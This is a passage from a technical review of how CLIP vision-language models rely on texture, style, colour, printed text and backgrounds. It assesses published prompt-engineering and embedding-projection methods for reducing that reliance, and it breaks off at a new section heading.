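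The wording of the prompt hardly changes CLIP's own shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues tried the category name alone, the name after "a photo of a", and an average over 80 templates. For ViT-L/14, the shape bias stayed between 60.2% and 61.0%. None of these prompts was designed to steer the model towards shape or texture.

They did try steering chat models built on image encoders. Some prompts asked for "the primary shape" or "the primary texture" in the image, and a language model searched for wordings with a stronger effect. The largest range was from 49% to 72%, in InternVL-Chat 1.1, with little change in accuracy. It was usually easier to push the models towards texture than towards shape. The search used the test images, so the prompts it found may not work as well on new images.

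Altering the image had a much larger effect. Adding noise, which hides fine texture, raised the same model's shape bias to 91.7%. Cutting the image into small patches and shuffling them, which destroys the outline, lowered it to 6.1%. The model can therefore use shape or texture when the other is missing, but a prompt doesn't make it ignore a cue that is present. People also find it hard to ignore shape. When Geirhos and colleagues told volunteers to do so and name the texture, their shape bias fell only to about 70%.

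### When texture is the right cue

Gavrikov and colleagues point out that the shape label and the texture label of a cue-conflict image are both correct, since the image contains both kinds of information. The test measures a model's preference between the two, not how many ordinary photographs it gets wrong because of texture.

ImageNet-X adds human annotations to ImageNet's validation photographs, marking those in which the object has an unusual texture, colour, pose or other property. Vishniakov and colleagues tested two CLIP models and two supervised ones, dividing each model's error rate on each marked subset by its overall error rate. Texture had the highest ratio for all four models, so an unusual texture is a serious problem for both kinds.

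The CLIP models had lower ratios, partly because a higher overall error rate limits how high the ratio can go. The CLIP ViT-B/16 was wrong on 33% of ImageNet, so its ratio could not exceed 3, while the supervised ViT was wrong on 14.5%, so its ratio could reach almost 7. Tu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing effective robustness on each subset. CLIP models still did better than the other models on unusual textures and colours, but followed the same trend on backgrounds.

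Whether texture is a core feature depends on which classes the model has to distinguish. Texture is a poor guide to whether something is a cat or a bottle, because a ceramic bottle can be painted with a fur pattern. But leopards and jaguars have similar outlines, and the pattern of their spots is one of the best ways to tell them apart. Texture is also one of the best ways to distinguish many fabrics, fungi and kinds of stone.

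Tu and colleagues compared seven pairs of fine-tuned CLIP models that differed in input resolution. In one pair, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION, raising the resolution from 224 to 384 pixels increased ImageNet accuracy from 83% to 85% but lowered shape bias from 45% to 33%. Accuracy also fell from 22% to 21% on Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the original textures with those of paintings. Fine surface detail seems to help the model classify ordinary photographs but hurt its accuracy when textures change.

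### Sketches and other styles

CLIP's high accuracy on sketches and artistic renditions was part of the 2021 case for its robustness, but its training data include many such pictures, some nearly identical to test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for 1,553 of the 50,889 pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings. ImageNet's training set had them for only 18.

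A model trained on LAION also classified sketches more accurately when its training data contained a closer match. It classified 35% correctly when the closest training image had a similarity of only 0.38, measured as the cosine between the two pictures' CLIP image embeddings, and up to 69% when the training data contained a copy. This correlation could have another cause, because typical, clearly drawn sketches are both easier to recognise and more likely to have close matches.

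The researchers therefore removed the close matches and trained CLIP again. For each test picture, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than the most similar photograph in ImageNet's training set. This left LAION no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet was. From a de-duplicated set of 200 million images, they deleted 8.3 million for ImageNet-Sketch and 5.7 million for ImageNet-R, a collection of art, cartoons and other renditions.

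| Accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before pruning | 48.6% | 72.6% |
| CLIP after pruning for that test set | 43.2% | 68.3% |
| Relative drop | 11.08% | 5.99% |
| ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet | 27.6% | 39.8% |

Even without the close matches, CLIP still did far better than the ImageNet network. But the pruning removed only pictures that resembled particular test images. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, similar sketches of dogs were removed, but many sketches of other animals and objects stayed. CLIP could still learn from those how pencil lines depict objects.

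The CLIP models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues later trained only on natural photographs generalised to renditions about as poorly as models trained on ImageNet. The two experiments suggest that CLIP needs sketches in its training data, though not near-copies of the test sketches. Its accuracy on sketches is useful, but it is weak evidence that CLIP would be accurate on a style missing from that data.

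Results from Vishniakov and colleagues fit this explanation. They compared CLIP models trained on LAION-400M with supervised models on several ImageNet variants, and CLIP did better only on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. In the pruning study, these were also the two test sets with millions of unusually close matches in LAION, while the other four had fewer than 400,000 each. The supervised models had their own advantage, having trained on ImageNet's classes.

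CLIP's score can respond to style even when the model classifies sketches accurately. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared image collections by their average affinity with hundreds of descriptive words. ImageNet-Sketch had a higher affinity than ImageNet with "colorless", "gray" and "cartoon", and a lower affinity with the names of colours. The words whose affinity rose most from ImageNet to ImageNet-R included "cartoon", "painting" and "tattooed".

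Like a background, a style affects the prediction only if it favours some classes over others. For example, ImageNet has a class called "comic book", and a cartoon of a dog might score higher with that name because of its style. We can't tell from accuracy on sketches how often this happens, because sketches also lack the colour and detail that help identify the object.

### Colour

Gare and colleagues also tested whether CLIP recognises fruit and vegetables in unusual colours. They took 37 classes from a public dataset and combined each class name with nine colours to make search phrases such as "purple lemon". They collected 20 web images per phrase and removed irrelevant results by hand. A CLIP ResNet-50 classified 81.02% of the dataset's standard test images correctly, but only 51.25% of the colour variants. In one example, CLIP's prediction for a yellow aubergine shifted towards "lemon".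 Prompts that list visual attributes raised accuracy on the colour variants by only about 4 percentage points.

Gare and colleagues attribute the whole 30-point fall to colour, but the two sets differ in other ways. The colour variants come from a web search instead of the original dataset, and they include sketches, drawings and artificially coloured pictures. Combining every class with every colour also produces ordinary phrases such as "yellow lemon". Comparing accuracy on usual and unusual colours within the web images would test the effect of colour better, because both groups would come from the same kind of search. The results cover only one small model, whose strong texture bias may make it unusually sensitive to surface appearance.

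CLIP can also match a colour to the wrong object. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) placed photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side and had CLIP choose the colour of one of them from five options, using prompts of the form "In this picture, the color of the lemon is purple".

| Images | Named object's colour | Other object's colour |
|---|---|---|
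| One object, natural colour | 92.9% | not applicable |
| Two objects, natural colours | 1.1% | 93.2% |
| Two objects, unnatural colours | 43.6% | 51.7% |

When a picture showed a lemon and an aubergine, CLIP labelled the lemon purple. Its accuracy was 1.1%, against 20% for random guessing among five colours, which indicates a systematic preference for the wrong answer. In generated images of objects with unnatural colours, CLIP chose between the two visible colours almost at random.

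Yamada and colleagues explain this by treating the image and the text as unordered collections of concepts. "Lemon" already implies yellow, so the word "yellow" adds little. The word "purple" accounts for some of the aubergine, which the text otherwise leaves out.

A rough calculation shows how this could produce the wrong answer. Suppose the embedding of "purple lemon" is the sum of the embeddings of its two words, rescaled to length 1. Its affinity with image $x$ is then

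$$A(x,\text{purple lemon})=\frac{A(x,\text{lemon})+A(x,\text{purple})}{\sqrt{2+2c}},$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of "lemon" and "purple". Both colours are equally visible in the picture, so assume that the numerator is the same for "yellow lemon". The denominator is larger for "yellow lemon", because "lemon" and "yellow" have more similar embeddings. If $c$ is 0.5 for yellow and 0.2 for purple, "purple lemon" scores about 12% higher. An affinity of 0.25 for "yellow lemon" would become 0.28 for "purple lemon", enough to multiply the odds by about 20 at a temperature of 0.01.

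When the lemon is red and the aubergine green, neither colour is closely related to "lemon", so the advantage largely disappears, consistent with the nearly even split in the last row of the table. The values of $c$ are invented and real text embeddings are only roughly sums, but the calculation shows that the error can occur even if CLIP encodes both colours correctly.

The effect also occurs beyond pairs of pictures on a white background. Yamada and colleagues inspected 100 of CLIP's mistakes on colour questions in VQAv2 and attributed about half of them to this confusion. Larger encoders did not solve the problem, and the CLIP encoders tested answered with the other object's colour between 84% and 94% of the time. OFA, which learned by generating text instead of contrasting image-text pairs, gave the right colour 85.5% of the time.

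Where a colour appears can decide whether it is a core feature. *From What to How* describes a classifier, trained on image embeddings from a CLIP model for skin lesions, that associated reddish backgrounds with lesions other than melanoma. When the researchers added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. This is stronger evidence about colour than the fruit test because the lesions stayed the same, though the classifier learned from labelled images and did not use text prompts.

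The researchers then retrained the classifier while randomly varying the part of the embedding that represented redness. Adding red now lowered accuracy on melanomas by about 5 points instead of 21. In the new classifier, redness counted as evidence for melanoma, which is medically reasonable if the red is in the lesion but not if it is in the surrounding skin. Similarly, colour is a core feature for judging whether a tomato is ripe, but only a clue to whether something is a tomato.

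### Words in the picture

Printed words can be an even stronger clue than water or colour, because they may repeat the caption almost exactly. The caption of a web photograph of a cereal packet, a book cover or a shop often contains the words visible in the image, so CLIP's loss rewards the model for recognising them.

The formula for the ideal score shows why a word can outweigh an object. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the printed word "piano" appears in 1% of pictures captioned "piano" and 0.001% of those captioned "mug". Seeing the word then multiplies the odds of "piano" over "mug" by 1,000. At a temperature of 0.01, this adds 0.069 of affinity, more than twice the 0.03 from water in the earlier duck example, because a printed word is usually much more specific than a background. The word "piano" written on a mug could therefore overcome a clear lead from the mug itself.

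Gavrikov and colleagues note that earlier research found units inside CLIP that respond to a concept however it is presented, which they say makes it possible to mislead CLIP by writing on an image. But reading text in an image can also help, because the word on a street sign or a medicine bottle may be the best evidence of what the object is.

*From What to How* searched for such errors systematically. The researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express each image embedding as a combination of a few components from a list of 30,000. Many components correspond to something recognisable. Some respond to captions, watermarks, brand logos or the letter "O", and others to clip art or video-game graphics. The researchers then estimated how much the affinity with a class name would fall if they set a given component to zero:

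$$R_j \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial A(x,t)}{\partial a_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is the strength of component $j$ in the image, and $R_j$ is its contribution to the score.

For each ImageNet class, they first measured how much every component normally contributes to the score of genuine examples. Next they looked for images of other things that also scored highly for the class name. If a component contributed more than three standard deviations above its normal level in such an image, they flagged it and inspected the images by hand. This produced more than 220 failure cases of four kinds:

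| Kind of failure | Cases | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Compound nouns | 78 | Part of a name such as "Egyptian cat" can match something else |
| Ambiguous words | 76 | "Crane" is both a bird and a machine |
| Spurious correlations | 57 | A feature that often accompanies the class raises the score |
| Text in images | 21 | Printed words raise the score |

About two-thirds of the cases come from the wording of class names. A photograph of a construction crane does show a crane, so the score reflects the main object and the error comes from the prompt. The compound nouns cause a problem similar to the one with "waterbird". The counts are of distinct patterns found in a sample of ImageNet, so they don't measure how common each kind of error is in practice. Printed text would probably matter far more in a collection of posters or product photographs.

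The researchers next tested how well several CLIP models could separate genuine examples of a class from these misleading images. They compared text prompts with linear classifiers, which learn each class from labelled image embeddings without using its name. Text prompts were more robust to spurious correlations, but much worse with ambiguous words and with text in images.

The choice of test images probably exaggerates both differences. The search began with pictures that CLIP had scored too highly when using text prompts, so the images were bound to be difficult for that method. The test for spurious correlations also included 50 known artefacts that earlier work had found through the mistakes of ImageNet classifiers, which may have made it harder for the linear classifiers.

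The result for ambiguous words is unsurprising, since a classifier trained on pictures of birds can't confuse two meanings of "crane". The result for printed text is more informative because both methods use the same image embeddings, so the embeddings must contain information that helps to distinguish a printed word from the object it names. Classifying with a text prompt doesn't fully use this information, perhaps because "piano" describes the instrument and the printed word equally well. Templates such as "an image of [class name]" helped with printed text, but helped less with ambiguous words.

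## Can prompts make the score follow the object?

Prompts are the easiest part of a CLIP classifier to change, because a new prompt needs no change to the model's weights. A prompt can't take the water out of an image's embedding, but it can change how much the water matters. The gap between two class scores is

$$A(x,t_1)-A(x,t_2)=\langle f(x),\,g(t_1)-g(t_2)\rangle .$$

The prompts affect the prediction only through the difference between their two text embeddings. If that difference reflected only the birds, the prediction would depend on the bird and not the water. Researchers have tried to approach this by describing the object, naming the background, choosing among ready-made prompts, or tuning the prompt on each test image.

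### Describing the object

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3, "What are useful features for distinguishing a [class] in a photo?" Each answer becomes a prompt, such as "waffle, which has a round shape". The class score is the average affinity over the set $D_y$ of prompts for class $y$:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{1}{|D_y|}\sum_{d\in D_y}A(x,d)$$

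Pratt, Covert and colleagues (2023), in *What Does a Platypus Look Like?*, had a language model write the complete prompts for each class.

Some descriptions are not visual. In an example on Menon and Vondrick's project page, ceviche has the highest average score, 28.2 (affinity multiplied by 100), ahead of cannoli with 25.5. One of the ceviche prompts is "marinated in citrus juice", which is hard to see in a photograph but scores 27.6.

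A more serious objection is that the content of the descriptions may hardly matter. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) replaced the descriptions with random words and characters, such as "foot loud", and used the same ones for every class. The table shows average accuracy over eight datasets for a CLIP ViT-B/32.

| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
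| None | 57.3% |
| GPT-3 descriptions of the class | 58.6% |
| Random words and characters | 58.6% |
| GPT-3 descriptions of a different class | 55.0% |
| A broad category, such as "food" | 59.0% |

*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) likewise found that large sets of descriptions from language models did about as well as random words. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging. Because an inner product is linear, an image's average affinity with several prompts equals its affinity with their average embedding. This average depends less on how any one prompt is worded.

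Descriptions of the wrong class lowered accuracy, so CLIP's text encoder is sensitive to what the descriptions contain. But correct descriptions seem to add little to what the class name already provides. On artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, GPT-3's descriptions lowered accuracy slightly, from 66.0% to 65.1%, while random words raised it to 67.3%.

Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, used reinforcement learning to search for the descriptions that suit image-text models best. They trained a language model to write text that scores highly with photographs of each class, and penalised it for straying too far from its original style. They repeated this for seven image-text models on six datasets of flowers, birds, pets, dogs, aircraft and cars. The new descriptions beat Radford and colleagues' 80 templates in 33 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset.

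In 26 of those 33 cases, much of the gain came from text with no information about the class, such as "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the class name. (Esfandiarpoor and colleagues call such text spurious, but the term is unrelated to spurious correlations in images.) Informative descriptions helped on their own in 19 cases, and in 15 of these, non-visual facts, such as that a bird lives in North America, were a major contributor.

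For OpenAI's CLIP on flowers, accuracy was 63.3% with the templates, 66.9% with descriptions of appearance and 73.5% with non-visual facts. The non-visual facts may have helped partly because a sentence about a "perennial plant" makes clear that the name refers to a plant. But when Roth and colleagues added the word "flower" to hand-written templates, accuracy rose by only 2 points. On birds, descriptions of appearance did better than non-visual facts, at 53.4% versus 50.4%. Adding facts about habitat is also risky if the aim is to ignore the background.

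The class name is another obstacle. Li and colleagues' concept descriptions, which didn't contain the class name, lost more than half their affinity when the object was missing. Most of the prompts above include the name, which brings in whatever scenery CLIP associates with it. But Gare and colleagues found that removing the class name from Menon and Vondrick's descriptions cut ImageNet accuracy from 59.5% to 15.5%.

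Gare and colleagues' remedy is to choose attributes using labelled photographs. They compute each photograph's affinity with a large pool of attributes, train a linear classifier on those affinities and keep the attributes with the highest weights for each class. The next table gives ImageNet accuracy for a CLIP ResNet-50, which reaches 55.3% with the class name alone.

| Attributes | Without the class name | With the class name |
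|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 descriptions | 15.5% | 59.5% |
| Five per class, selected from the GPT-3 pool | 19.4% | not reported |
| Five per class, selected from a larger pool | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| 100 per class, selected from a larger pool | not reported | 60.8% |
| Whole larger pool, weighted using 16 images per class | 45.5% | not reported |

Selection finds more useful attributes, but they don't necessarily describe the object. For sketches, for example, Gare and colleagues want the method to pick up cues such as "colorless". If nearly every duck in the labelled images were on water, a word for water could also rank highly.

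High accuracy also doesn't prove that the meaning of the words matters. In one of Gare and colleagues' controls, a linear classifier that received only an image's affinities with random strings reached 65.4% on ImageNet, against 71.1% with real attributes. Given enough labelled images, a classifier can use even meaningless text as reference points in the embedding space.

All these figures are overall accuracies, so we can't tell from them whether descriptions help with birds on unusual backgrounds. Using descriptions requires a language model, or labelled images for attribute selection, but the user can store one averaged embedding per class and then classify as fast as with default prompts.

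### Naming the background

An, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *PerceptionCLIP*, do the opposite and put the background into every prompt. Their method first estimates the context of the image and then classifies the object given that context. Let $\ell(y,z)$ be 100 times the affinity of the image with a prompt for class $y$ in context $z$, such as "a photo of a landbird, on water". (The factor of 100 is CLIP's usual scaling, which the paper's formulas leave out.) The estimated probability of each context is

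$$\hat p(z\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{y}\exp(\ell(y,z)/T)}{\sum_{z'}\sum_{y}\exp(\ell(y,z')/T)} ,$$

where raising $T$ above 1 makes the estimate less confident. The class probabilities are then a weighted average over contexts:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z \hat p(z\mid x)\,\frac{\exp \ell(y,z)}{\sum_{y'}\exp \ell(y',z)}$$

With $T=1$, this is the same as adding up $\exp\ell(y,z)$ over all contexts for each class and picking the largest total.

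An and colleagues suspect that specifying the background minimises its influence. They also point out that a background named in every class prompt can't single out one class. But that can't be the whole explanation, because if a prompt's embedding were simply the sum of its parts, "on water" would add the same amount to the scores for "landbird" and "waterbird", and an image with water in it would still be biased towards "waterbird" as much as before.

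Rescaling the text embeddings to length 1 could cause the difference, as in the earlier purple lemon calculation. "Waterbird" already implies water, so rescaling shrinks the score for "waterbird, on water" more than the score for "landbird, on water".

Take the landbird on water that CLIP misclassified at the start, with affinities of 0.28 for "landbird" and 0.29 for "waterbird". Suppose the image has an affinity of 0.25 with "on water" and 0.20 with "on land". Let the cosine similarity between a bird's name and a context be 0.6 when they match and 0.5 when they don't. The formula from the lemon example then gives these scores, with $T=1$:

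| Context in both prompts | Affinity, "landbird" | Affinity, "waterbird" | Probability of landbird | Weight of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.290 | 27% | |
| "on water" | 0.306 | 0.302 | 60% | 93% |
| "on land" | 0.268 | 0.283 | 19% | 7% |

The weighted average is 57% for landbird, so the prediction is now correct. This correction depends on recognising the context, because naming the wrong one makes the error worse. With $T=3$, the weight of "on water" falls to 71% and the prediction returns to "waterbird", by 52% to 48%. These inputs are invented, but they show how naming a background can reduce its effect on the margin.

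The discount also applies when the background helps. A waterbird on water loses some of the advantage the water gave it, so average accuracy can fall. The results on Waterbirds fit this. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Model | No background named | Land and water | Eleven contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.5% / 16.1% | 88.8% / 16.1% | 90.3% / 35.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 87.3% / 47.3% | 89.8% / 66.1% | 78.6% / 60.3% |
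| ViT-B/16 | 87.3% / 26.8% | 83.0% / 16.1% | 85.8% / 41.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 90.6% / 44.6% | 86.4% / 44.9% | 87.7% / 61.1% |

Naming only land and water in the prompts had mixed effects. The longer list, which adds contexts such as "in forest" and "on a branch", raised worst-group accuracy and lowered average accuracy for all four models.

An and colleagues ran this test on the Waterbirds training set, which has only 56 waterbirds on land. When that group is the worst, one image changes the worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points. But for ViT-L/14 with eleven contexts, the worst-group accuracy of 61.12% matches 646 correct out of the 1,057 waterbirds on water. The worst group therefore now seems to be one with its usual background, as we would expect from the discount.

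Heatmaps provide some direct evidence that the method shifts attention to the object. An and colleagues computed them for Waterbirds images and compared the average intensity on the bird and on the background. The bird's share was 62.8% with no context in the prompt, 66.3% with the correct context, and slightly below 63% with either the wrong context or random strings.

They also tested whether random words would help as much as context descriptions, using a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Naming contexts such as image quality and artistic medium raised accuracy from 66.7% to 68.8%, while random strings of the same length raised it to 67.6%. The meaning of the added words therefore accounts for a little over half of the gain.

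The user must know in advance which contexts might matter. The reported results also use the best of four values of $T$ (1, 3, 5 and 10) for each dataset, and choosing it requires labelled images. Classification needs no extra passes through the encoders, but the number of stored text embeddings multiplies with every attribute. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, combining An and colleagues' 4 backgrounds, 9 levels of quality, 4 conditions and 10 kinds of art would require 1.44 million embeddings.

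### Choosing the prompt that separates the classes

The method in *SAGE* requires no list of backgrounds. It starts from Radford and colleagues' 80 templates, such as "a bright photo of a" or "a sketch of a", and picks one for each image. For template $j$, with $t_y^j$ as its prompt for class $y$, the separation score is the gap between the highest and lowest class scores:

$$\sigma_j(x)=\max_y A(x,t_y^j)-\min_y A(x,t_y^j)$$

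The template with the largest separation then makes the prediction. With two classes, the separation is simply the margin.

The reasoning is that an unusual background pulls against the object. A landbird on water gives "landbird" a lead, and the water takes some of it away. A template that is less sensitive to water should leave a wider gap. But a template that is very sensitive to water can also produce a wide gap, in favour of the wrong class. The numbers in this example are invented:

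| Template | Lead from the bird | Pull from the water | Separation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a" | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | landbird |
| "a bright photo of a" | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | landbird |
| "a photo of a large" | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | waterbird |

The method would pick the better template if it had only "a photo of a" and "a bright photo of a" to choose from, but with all three it picks the one that gives the wrong answer. Separation tracks robustness only if templates differ more in how they respond to the object than to the background.

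*SAGE* concludes in its theorem that a strong bias leaves the correct class with a probability near zero, so the wrong class would win by a wide margin. It then justifies its method by assuming that bias brings the probabilities of the correct and wrong classes close together. Either can happen, depending on how strong the background is, and the theory doesn't settle which is more common.

*Spurious Feature Eraser* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier method, test-time prompt tuning, can lower CLIP's worst-group accuracy. The method adjusts the prompt to make CLIP confident and consistent across random crops of an image, but in one of the paper's examples, CLIP was more confident about a desert background than about the animal in front of it. With this method, worst-group accuracy fell from 40.0% to 34.4% on Waterbirds and from 66.4% to 55.3% on pictures of camels and deer,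 but rose from 42.0% to 72.5% on pictures of spiders and crabs.

Separation still worked fairly well in *SAGE*'s own tests. The table shows average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for two CLIP models, along with the mean of all five models tested.

| Prompt | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 | Mean of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 88.7% / 41.0% | 88.6% / 27.6% | 84.1% / 36.7% |
| One template at random | 87.3% / 45.8% | 92.1% / 39.6% | 87.8% / 40.1% |
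| All 80 templates | 92.7% / 48.4% | 93.2% / 33.3% | 89.7% / 36.2% |
| Template with the widest separation | 91.5% / 41.3% | 90.2% / 47.8% | 88.9% / 44.9% |

On average, selection raised worst-group accuracy by 8.2 points over the default prompt, while a random template raised it by 3.4. For ResNet-50, a random template and the full set of 80 both beat selection. Average accuracy across the five models was higher with selection than with the default prompt, but slightly lower than with all 80 templates.

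The evidence is stronger on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the non-core feature is gender. Selection raised mean worst-group accuracy from 75.3% to 80.6%, while a random template gave 74.9%. Templates with larger separation scores tended to have higher worst-group accuracy in all five models. *SAGE* reports this correlation only for CelebA, so it doesn't show the same link for backgrounds.

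Although the method can choose a different template for each image, it mostly picks the same one throughout a dataset. One likely reason is that some templates place the class embeddings further apart, which widens the separation for many images regardless of what they show. With more than two classes, the separation also measures the top class's lead over the least plausible class instead of its closest rival, so a prompt could score well by helping to distinguish a dog from a guitar without helping to distinguish a dog from a horse.

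The method needs no labels and no knowledge of the background. It stores 80 text embeddings per class and computes 80 times as many inner products, which is still little work compared with encoding the image.

### Tuning the prompt on each image

Ma and colleagues' Spurious Feature Eraser adjusts the prompt for each test image to keep the background from influencing the answer. The words "a photo of a" enter the text encoder as a sequence of vectors. The method changes these vectors until CLIP scores all classes equally on the background alone, then classifies the full image with the adjusted prompt.

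If $x_e$ is the background image and there are $K$ classes, the method minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x_e)\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big)=\ln K+\sum_y p(y\mid x_e)\ln p(y\mid x_e).$$

This reaches zero when every class has the same probability, which means every class is equally similar to the background. If an image's embedding is roughly the sum of an object part and a background part, the background no longer contributes to the margin between classes. The method targets that contribution directly, whereas *SAGE* assumes that a wide margin reflects the object.

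A prompt that gave every class the same score for every image would also satisfy this condition. To prevent that, Ma and colleagues add a term that rewards confident predictions on the parts of the image they want to keep.

Their clearest example is a spider on a beach, which CLIP tends to call a crab. They used image generators to show spiders and crabs in each other's usual settings, and did the same for camels and deer. They used the Segment Anything model to locate the object and hence the background. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, and includes a simpler method that masks the background.

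| Dataset | Original CLIP | Background masked | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiders and crabs | 66.0% / 42.0% | 91.4% / 90.4% | 95.3% / 94.7% |
| Camels and deer | 83.2% / 66.4% | 93.6% / 87.2% | 95.7% / 91.6% |
| Waterbirds | 67.7% / 40.0% | 72.0% / 51.5% | 78.2% / 65.3% |

Tuning raised accuracy on pictures of spiders on a beach from 42.0% to 94.7%, but masking achieved most of that gain. On Waterbirds, tuning beat masking by a wider margin. Both methods are given the object's location, which is a large advantage over the other prompts. The spider and camel pictures also come from a procedure designed to find CLIP's weaknesses, so ordinary photographs would leave less room for improvement.

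Average accuracy rose on all three datasets with this model. But tuning BLIP-2, another image-text model, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 28.2% to 34.7% while lowering average accuracy from 57.7% to 55.6%.

Ma and colleagues also tried the method without locating the background. They used the image's four corners and similar pictures from unrelated classes as examples of what to ignore. Mean accuracy on three sets of real photographs rose from 25.8% to 40.5%. But they concentrated on classes where CLIP performs poorly, so the effect on easier photographs is unclear. Removing the background's influence could lower accuracy when the object is small and the setting is a useful clue.

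This method needs the most computation of the prompt methods. The others can compute their text embeddings once, but for every test image this one has to run the text encoder on a prompt for each class and calculate gradients. It may also need a segmentation model to find the background.

The Waterbirds results in these papers don't show which method is best. Before any correction, worst-group accuracy for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 was 44.6% in An and colleagues' tests, 27.6% in *SAGE* and 32.9% in Ma and colleagues' tests. The papers use different prompt wording and images, which change the baseline by about as much as some of the methods do.

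All three also use the class names "landbird" and "waterbird", and CLIP does much worse with these than with species names. If a prompt method still helped with species names, that would be better evidence that it corrects CLIP's associations and not just a poor choice of class names.

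## Can background signals be removed from the embeddings without retraining?

A user can edit CLIP's embeddings before comparing them. If one direction in the embedding space represents the background, subtracting an image's component along that direction should leave a score that depends on the object. The subtraction is easy, but finding the right direction is much harder, and subtracting the wrong one can do more harm than leaving the background in.

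### Projection in two dimensions

Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates. The first describes the bird, with positive values for waterbirds, and the second describes the background, with positive values for water. Let the text "waterbird" be (0.8, 0.6), because CLIP associates the word partly with water, and let "landbird" be its negative. A landbird on water at (−0.5, 0.87) then scores

$$-0.5\times 0.8+0.87\times 0.6=0.12$$

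with "waterbird" and −0.12 with "landbird", so CLIP misclassifies it. Dropping the second coordinate leaves (−0.5, 0), which scores −0.40 with "waterbird", and the prediction becomes correct.

Dropping a coordinate is the simplest kind of projection. For any direction $v$ of length 1, projection removes the component of $x$ along it:

$$x' = x-\langle x,v\rangle v$$

Here $v$ is known to be (0, 1), but in a real model a method has to estimate the background direction. Suppose the estimate is (0.6, 0.8), which points mostly towards water but partly towards waterbirds. A waterbird on water at (0.5, 0.87) originally scores 0.92 with "waterbird". Nearly all of its length lies along the estimated direction. Removing that part leaves about (−0.10, 0.07), which scores −0.03, and the prediction changes from correct to wrong.

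The table shows the "waterbird" score for all four groups. A positive score means CLIP answers "waterbird".

| Image | Original | True direction removed | (0.6, 0.8) removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | 0.12 (wrong) | −0.40 | −0.26 |
| Waterbird on land | −0.12 (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.92 | 0.40 | −0.03 (wrong) |
| Landbird on land | −0.92 | −0.40 | 0.03 (wrong) |

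Projecting out the faulty direction corrects the two groups that CLIP got wrong but misclassifies the two it got right, because water in the background now shifts the prediction toward "landbird". In this example, projection classifies all four groups correctly if the estimated direction is within about 30 degrees of the true one, but the estimate (0.6, 0.8) is 37 degrees away.

Projecting the direction $v$ out of either the image embedding $x$ or the text embedding $t$ gives the same score, $\langle x,t\rangle-\langle x,v\rangle\langle v,t\rangle$. Only rescaling the text embeddings afterwards could change the prediction.

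### Projecting the text embeddings

In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) edited only the text embeddings. They first measured how much background information the class prompts carried. The "landbird" prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with a prompt for land and 0.66 with a prompt for water. The "waterbird" prompt scored 0.65 with land and 0.70 with water.

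To remove several directions at once, they put the embeddings of the background prompts into the columns of a matrix $A$ and multiplied each class embedding by

$$P_0=I-A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top .$$

This plain projection helped only sometimes. With a CLIP ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 39.6% to 48.1%, but on CelebA, the hair-colour test, it fell from 75.9% to 61.4%.

Chuang and colleagues then added a calibration step based on pairs of prompts that name the same class with different backgrounds, such as a landbird with water and a landbird with land. After the correction, the two prompts in a pair should have nearly the same embedding. If there are $n$ pairs and $r_i$ is the difference between the two embeddings in pair $i$, the corrected matrix is

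$$P^*=P_0\Big(I+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i r_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

The difference $r_i$ leaves out most of what the prompts share, including the bird, and the inverse shrinks any component along $r_i$. For a single pair with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the squared length of $r_i$ is 0.2, so the paper's setting of $\lambda=1000$ shrinks that component by a factor of 201.

Calibration raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 74.0% for the ResNet-50 and from 45.3% to 68.8% for a ViT-L/14, with little change in average accuracy. It also reversed the damage on CelebA, where the ResNet-50 reached 82.2%. Increasing $\lambda$ from 200 to 1000 raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 2.2 points but lowered average accuracy by 2.1 points.

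Image generation also shows that the correction weakened the link between "waterbird" and water. Stable Diffusion, which generates images from CLIP text embeddings, produced waterbirds only on water before the correction, but on both land and water afterwards. However, taking the difference within each pair cancels only the bird named in it. If CLIP associates the word "water" itself with ducks, the difference between "water" and "land" will still point partly towards ducks.

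### Asking a language model for directions

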